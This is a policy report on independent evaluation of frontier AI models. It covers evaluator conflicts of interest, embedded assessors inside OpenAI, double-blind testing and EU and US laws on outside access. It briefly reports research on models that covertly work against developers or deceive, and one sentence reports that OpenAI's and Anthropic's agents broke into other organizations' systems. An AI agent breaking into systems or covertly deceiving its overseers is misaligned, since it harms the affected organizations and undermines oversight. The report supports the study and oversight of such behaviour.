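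Companies have reasons to tolerate criticism. They want outside tests because people distrust company-run tests, and praise from an evaluator known for flattery is worth little. Dropping a respected tester right after a harsh report would also look bad if outsiders found out.

An evaluator that works with several developers also has less to fear from any one of them. Apollo Research argues that outside groups can pool their expertise and use it across the industry, but only if outside assessment becomes normal practice and isn't limited to one cooperative developer.

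Changing who pays would solve part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund modeled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers. Such a fund could keep paying an evaluator's staff after a harsh report, but it couldn't guarantee them access to the developer's next model.

### What would count as evidence of bias

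*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's past assessments by the company's role. The 12 marked "Partnership" all cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three marked "No company involvement" cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that have released many models for anyone to download.

To test for bias, researchers could give the same released model and the same tests to two teams, one with a long partnership with the developer and one without. This would be more informative than checking whether METR writes more gently about its partners, because the models differ in ability and risk, so a difference in tone could be fair. Comparing drafts with published reports would show what changed after the company's review. To find out whether harsh reports cause evaluators to lose access, researchers would need a record of every invitation, refusal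 and lapse, which companies don't normally publish.

Some evidence suggests that invited evaluators can publish findings that are uncomfortable for the developer. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a recent METR report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. The report led to calls for new regulation. However, a finding that a company's AI is unusually powerful may please investors as much as it worries regulators.

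### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines what happens after a report comes out. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and testing organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings and looked for public responses:

| Step | Findings |
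|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Unfavorable test results that could indicate a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The researchers counted a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access as a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, got a response. They also found that 40 of the 211 unfavorable findings had influenced public policy, but only one case involved binding action.

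The study would count a company that quietly fixed a problem as having done nothing. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share without a fix would fall from 86% to 43%. The study therefore can't show how often companies ignored a finding, but it shows that outsiders can rarely confirm that a company acted on one. This weakens one of the main arguments for accepting a developer's conditions, that early testers can get problems fixed.

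The study doesn't measure whether evaluators soften their reports. The 211 unfavorable findings show that many critical results reach the public, but any result that an evaluator dropped to protect its access would not be in the sample. The sample also includes academics who may not have needed an invitation. A useful next step would be to compare the share of unfavorable findings in reports produced with and without the developer's help.

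### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, several AI companies offered evaluators much deeper access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, links to posts by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supporting embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman made OpenAI's pledge on 12 September, after Anthropic had made its own and details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the field.

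An embedded evaluator can study risks that API tests can't detect. For example, if a company lets agents write its code, the risk depends on what those agents are allowed to do and who monitors them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers start with the monitoring of their internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months.

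Even extensive access can be of little use if the developer keeps too much control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before the work starts, so that a developer can't restrict them once it sees where an inquiry is heading. Developer-managed devices and activity logs protect trade secrets, but they may also let the developer watch the evaluator's work. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the pledges "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

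On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
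| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, found by analyzing the inside of models | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their full reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

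Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace.

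Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for cuts to protect intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived people far more often than the released ones, Transluce couldn't include this in the report.

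A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. Transluce can take disputes to the same committee. It will also tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The rules on conversations with employees are stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo calls such permission to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

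### How the agreements compare with the pledge

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But OpenAI didn't mention the September pledge, so Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating to a weaker promise.

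Mowshowitz also doubts that all four arrangements amount to outside scrutiny. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two assessors appeared to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would give an employee good reason not to warn the assessors about a manager.

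OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Mowshowitz is right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has broken its promise or is still working toward keeping it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of the next assessment are still open.

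More access wouldn't automatically make the reports reliable either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that outsiders' access produces useful results. Suppose an assessor reads 3,000 transcripts and finds no deception. If the assessor drew them at random, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. If the company picked them, the assessor learns almost nothing about the rest. The assessor therefore needs to control how the sample is chosen as well as be allowed to read it.

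### AEF-1 and the objection about future access

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, in 2025. One condition is that the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, and they can use a checklist to report the conditions they worked under. METR and Transluce have both used it.

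Evaluators helped write the rules they work under. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the people who wrote AEF-1. The forum's letter lists their employers as Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organizations can meet.

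The September letter goes further than the parts of AEF-1 on control and conflicts. It says evaluators shouldn't do significant business with the companies that host them. Companies should give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, let them speak to employees one to one, and limit redactions to a fixed period and a few protected interests. OpenAI's list of approved employees and its ban on publishing results about internal models don't meet these standards.

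Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the tested company during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. When METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

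That answer was accurate, which makes the case a strong argument for changing the question. METR disclosed the conflict in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist didn't ask about it. A less careful evaluator could have completed the form correctly without disclosing the conflict anywhere. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help in such cases if the protocols also cover discussions about employment.

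AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prevent a competitor of the tested company from controlling the evaluator, although it requires disclosure of any shares the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The hardest objection concerns future access. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who meets every condition on the checklist but worries that the company will never invite him back after an unfavorable report. Disclosure doesn't remove this worry, and nearly every evaluator who relies on invitations has it.

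People involved in AEF-1 had responded to an earlier post by Bak-Coleman by pointing to the standard, but that doesn't answer a criticism of the standard itself. The forum comes closer to an answer in its letter, where it asks companies not to retaliate and calls for funding that would continue after a harsh report. But a company can still choose another evaluator next time, and nobody could prove that this was retaliation.

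Longer agreements would help more. Adan and colleagues recommend written, multi-year access terms that all participants can see. An evaluator that had guaranteed access for two years and reported every quarter could publish the first few of its eight reports long before renewal. If an outside body assigned evaluators, companies could not choose their own, but they would have to accept this arrangement or be required to by law.

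### Double-blind testing

Evaluators who send private questions through an API also have to trust the developer not to store them or train on them. The developer, in turn, won't hand over its model's weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both sides.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem. The test ran on Google Cloud in secure enclaves, which keep data and programs hidden while they are in use. Each side submitted its confidential material, and software called PySyft handled the approvals and ran the test. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm that its material stayed private.

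OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried a similar setup in 2024, but only with a public model and public data, so neither had secrets at risk.

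This addresses one problem well, because Google can't train on questions it has never seen, and it can't polish particular answers before the report appears. The university group could use such a system to keep its 60 tasks secret.

But Google still chose to take part and selected a small model from an older generation. Google's cloud hosted the test, so evaluators have to trust the design of its secure hardware and software. They would also need to confirm that the model in the enclave was the one Google sells. Most importantly, although double-blind testing protects the questions, a developer that dislikes the results can still decline to take part again.

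### Questions to ask about a report

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary for evaluation reports. It covers how the evaluator was selected, conflicts of interest, payment, the level of access, and the time, money and computing available. Adan and colleagues also ask who defined the tests and the scoring. A reader can put the most useful questions to any report:

| Question | A reassuring answer | A reason for caution |
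|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tests? | The evaluator, before seeing any results | The company suggested the tests or selected the transcripts |
| Who paid? | An unrelated funder, or the company under terms that don't depend on the findings | The evaluator hopes for other work from the company |
| Who saw the draft? | Named people, with a time limit and narrow grounds for cuts | The company reviewed it, and the report doesn't explain what changed |
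| What did the company refuse? | A list of requests and answers | The report covers only the access the evaluator received |
| What happens next? | Access is guaranteed for a fixed period | The company is deciding whether to invite the evaluator again |

Refused requests are easy to overlook because they produce no results. If an evaluator asks for ten sets of records, receives seven and finds no problem, the evaluator can conclude only that those seven contained no problem they could detect. The company may have had a good reason to withhold the other three, such as customers' privacy, but readers need to know that they were withheld before treating the report as a clean result.

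## Access and protection that the law provides

Agreements with developers expire, and the developer decides whether to renew them, so an evaluator could rely on access only if a law guaranteed it. As of December 2026, none of the main European or American laws on AI gives an ordinary outside evaluator the right to test a commercial model, though some of them help evaluators in narrower ways.

| Law or code | Right to test | Right to publish | Protection from lawsuits | Status in December 2026 |
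|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Free access for evaluators the developer selects | Yes, usually after at most 30 business days | A promise not to retaliate | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Only for the EU's AI Office and its experts | No | No | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
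| Illinois SB 315 | Only for an auditor the developer hires | No | No | Audits start in 2028 |
| US anti-hacking law | No | No | Partial | In force |

### What the EU code promises evaluators

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers such as help with weapons. They can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign the code must prove compliance another way.

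*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises to evaluators. Neither Meta nor Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are on the list.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the text of the safety chapter. The chapter's signatories promise an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to models already on sale. These evaluators can use the most capable version of a model, read its reasoning where that exists, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards would help researchers who study cyberattacks separate a model's ability from the effect of its safeguards.

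Signatories also promise not to train on evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, and not to take legal or technical action against evaluators, such as suing them or closing their accounts, for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws.

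Under that procedure, a company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. This limits a developer's power to block publication, but six weeks is a long time for a new model. An evaluator who had reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day and waited the full six weeks would have published less than three weeks before Fable 5.2 was released.

The code calls for greater access for testing before release. Qualified outside evaluators should test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, and they should have adequate computing, engineering help and information. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the model's internal activity and its logits, the raw scores used to calculate log-probabilities. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas some testers now get only a few days.

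The extra time could make results more precise. In the earlier example, five groups shared an endpoint for five days, and each could make only 138 attempts at long tasks. If they had four weeks and spent two of those weeks running tests, each could make about 390 attempts. The margin of error on a score of 50% would fall from about 8 points to 5.

The developer can skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then justify the omission in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days would count as a proper search. A developer with unusually strict criteria might find nobody, but it would still have to treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty about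 the model's safety.

These promises cover only systemic risks, of which the code lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The university group couldn't use the code to get free access for a test of airline bookings. A benchmark of political persuasion might qualify, but the developer would choose among the applicants, using criteria it must publish. The promise not to retaliate also seems to cover only the evaluators the developer selects, so a paying customer who runs the same test can't rely on it.

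If a developer wrongly turns an evaluator away, the evaluator has no obvious way to enforce the code in court. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office now has a complaint tool, but the office would have to decide whether to act.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial or operational dependence on the developer. This could also cause problems for an organization that relies on one company's free tokens, since it could find it hard to keep working without them. The AI Office has held a workshop on these requirements and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

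### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office itself has much stronger rights. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't establish it, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Developers that refuse access face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

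*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can require a developer to provide a model's weights, source code and every level of access that employees have. It can set a minimum throughput so that a low rate limit doesn't delay the test. It can also make the developer turn off logging of what the testers do. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by comparison, have to ask the company for more access.

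The European Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel, most of whose members it describes as academics. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the past 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically exclude anyone. The rule addresses one of Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1, because it covers work for competitors as well as for the company under test. It also raises a practical problem, since Apollo Research, METR and Transluce gained much of their experience through agreements with developers.

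The experts must keep confidential information secret and have no separate right to publish. Their findings could lead to a fine or a safer model without the public getting a score to compare with the developer's.

The AI Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026 but has limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the office's evaluation unit just before enforcement began. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers technical discussions with developers and will use formal powers only when those aren't enough.

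The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that they covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. The requests stop short of demanding the models themselves.

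Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing incidents because it exempts research. If they are right, the AI Office could have strong powers over a finished product but weak ones over a dangerous model still in the laboratory. The office is also seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations, which could examine models at that earlier stage.

### Disclosure and audits in the United States

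California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that developers write these commitments themselves. A company could probably comply by accurately describing a small amount of outside testing. Neither state requires an independent audit (Cooley, 2026).

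Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to have an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

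An audit of this kind is different from a benchmark. If a developer's safety plan includes testing whether each new model will help with cyberattacks, an auditor could confirm, without sending the model a prompt, that the company ran the test, recorded the result and followed its rules for release. The audit would provide useful evidence that the company keeps its promises, but a customer couldn't learn from it how the model compares with others or whether the test was any good.

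The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer in order to be rehired the next year, as do evaluators who rely on invitations. A state body could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors or appointing them for fixed terms of several years.

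The auditor gets access to the necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If the redacted version left out a serious failure, regulators might need another legal route to discover it. DLA Piper also cites the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, as a sign that lawmakers elsewhere are considering independent audits.

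### Copyright and anti-hacking law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical controls that protect copyrighted works. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. Researchers asked for one that would cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behavior, but in October 2024 the office recommended against it. It recognized the value of the research but concluded that the main obstacle was companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

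This reasoning fits the evidence from account suspensions. A provider can ban a tester without alleging a breach of copyright law, and an exemption wouldn't reopen the account. The refusal still leaves some legal uncertainty for researchers who bypass a model's safeguards. An existing exemption for good-faith security research may not cover a study of bias. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027, and a new petition would be stronger if it documented projects that section 1201 itself had stopped.

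The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information don't exceed their authorized access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who sends risky prompts through a valid API account therefore has a good argument that breaking the provider's terms isn't hacking. The argument is weaker for someone who opens a new account under another name after a ban.

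In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy reassures researchers who look for flaws that would let someone steal data from a model's users, but it is less clearly relevant to those who test whether a chatbot flatters them. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing, and the department can withdraw it. A voluntary safe harbor could cover these gaps, at least for the companies that adopt one.

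### A precedent from social media

The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a legal right to access can work in practice. Article 40 gives qualifying researchers access to data for studying the systemic risks created by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requires the platform to provide the data.

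The second route opened only in October 2025, almost three years after the Act entered into force, because the Commission first had to adopt detailed rules. Researchers could use the first route earlier, but platforms often obstructed them. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made data requests burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect that data with automated tools.

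The legal right was therefore slow to produce usable data, and researchers needed a regulator willing to enforce it. But they were better off than AI evaluators are now, because the Commission could treat a restrictive clause in X's terms as a breach of the law. An evaluator who meets a similar clause in an AI company's terms usually has to obey it or risk losing the account.

The Act is only a partial model for AI because it gives researchers data about what happened on a platform, whereas a benchmark requires them to run new experiments, which use the provider's computers and may produce dangerous answers.

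### Objections to compelled access

Companies have four main objections to giving outsiders access by law: security, trade secrets, cost and unqualified testers.

Security is the most serious objection to giving evaluators a model's weights or a version without safeguards, because each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The EU code allows stricter criteria and fewer evaluators for the less protected versions, and developers can keep the model on their own hardware. Security is a poor reason to refuse ordinary API access, because companies already sell it to the public.

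Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets, but overly broad ones also prevent publication. The Digital Services Act is more balanced. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Vetted researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. Double-blind testing is another option.

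*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's public register, objected that a draft of the code went far beyond current norms by requiring computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access for evaluators. The final code kept the budgets and support but changed "non-restrictive" access to "adequate" access.

Computing costs seem manageable for a large developer. Li and colleagues' 108 attempts with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $9,700. Giving 100 evaluators the same amount of free use would cost about $970,000 at list prices, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Staff time could cost more, especially if evaluators need help with internal systems. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

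Another submission, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, proposed that the code encourage outside assessment before release only when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked in-house expertise and qualified assessors were available. The final code makes exceptions for similarly safe models and for developers that search for qualified assessors and find none, but in-house expertise doesn't exempt a developer from outside testing. This was the right choice, because even a company with expert staff has an interest in the result.

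Vetting is a reasonable answer to concerns about unqualified testers. For evaluation teams, the code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a widely used testing method of their own, or three years of work in the field. But if a regulator vetted each project separately, its decision could easily come after the model's successor had been released. With a standing list like the Commission's, the regulator could approve evaluators in advance and settle only the details of access for each model.

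### Which needs the law leaves out

The table shows the most that current laws and the EU code offer for each of an outside evaluator's six needs.

| Need | Help available | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable price | Free access under the EU code | Evaluators the developer selects |
| Throughput | Minimum set by the Commission; adequate resources under the code | The AI Office and its experts; selected evaluators |
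| Fixed version | None | Nobody outside the developer |
| Visible outputs | Reasoning and, for some tests, logits under the code | Selected evaluators |
| Permission to test | Promise not to retaliate under the code | Selected evaluators |
| Freedom to publish | Limit on delays under the code; the US Consumer Review Fairness Act | Selected evaluators; individual US customers |

No law requires a provider to keep a model unchanged during an outside test or available afterwards. The code comes closest by requiring developers to update their reports to the AI Office when a model changes materially, including a version number and the date of the change. Developers have to publish only a summary of these reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must also keep technical documents for at least ten years after a model goes on sale, but they don't have to keep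 the model running.

Legislators could require providers to announce every change and to keep retired snapshots available to approved evaluators for a year or two. Providers would have to store the weights and load them on request, which would cost far less than serving an old model to every customer. Without such a rule, researchers have no legal way to stop a provider from shutting down a snapshot they rely on.
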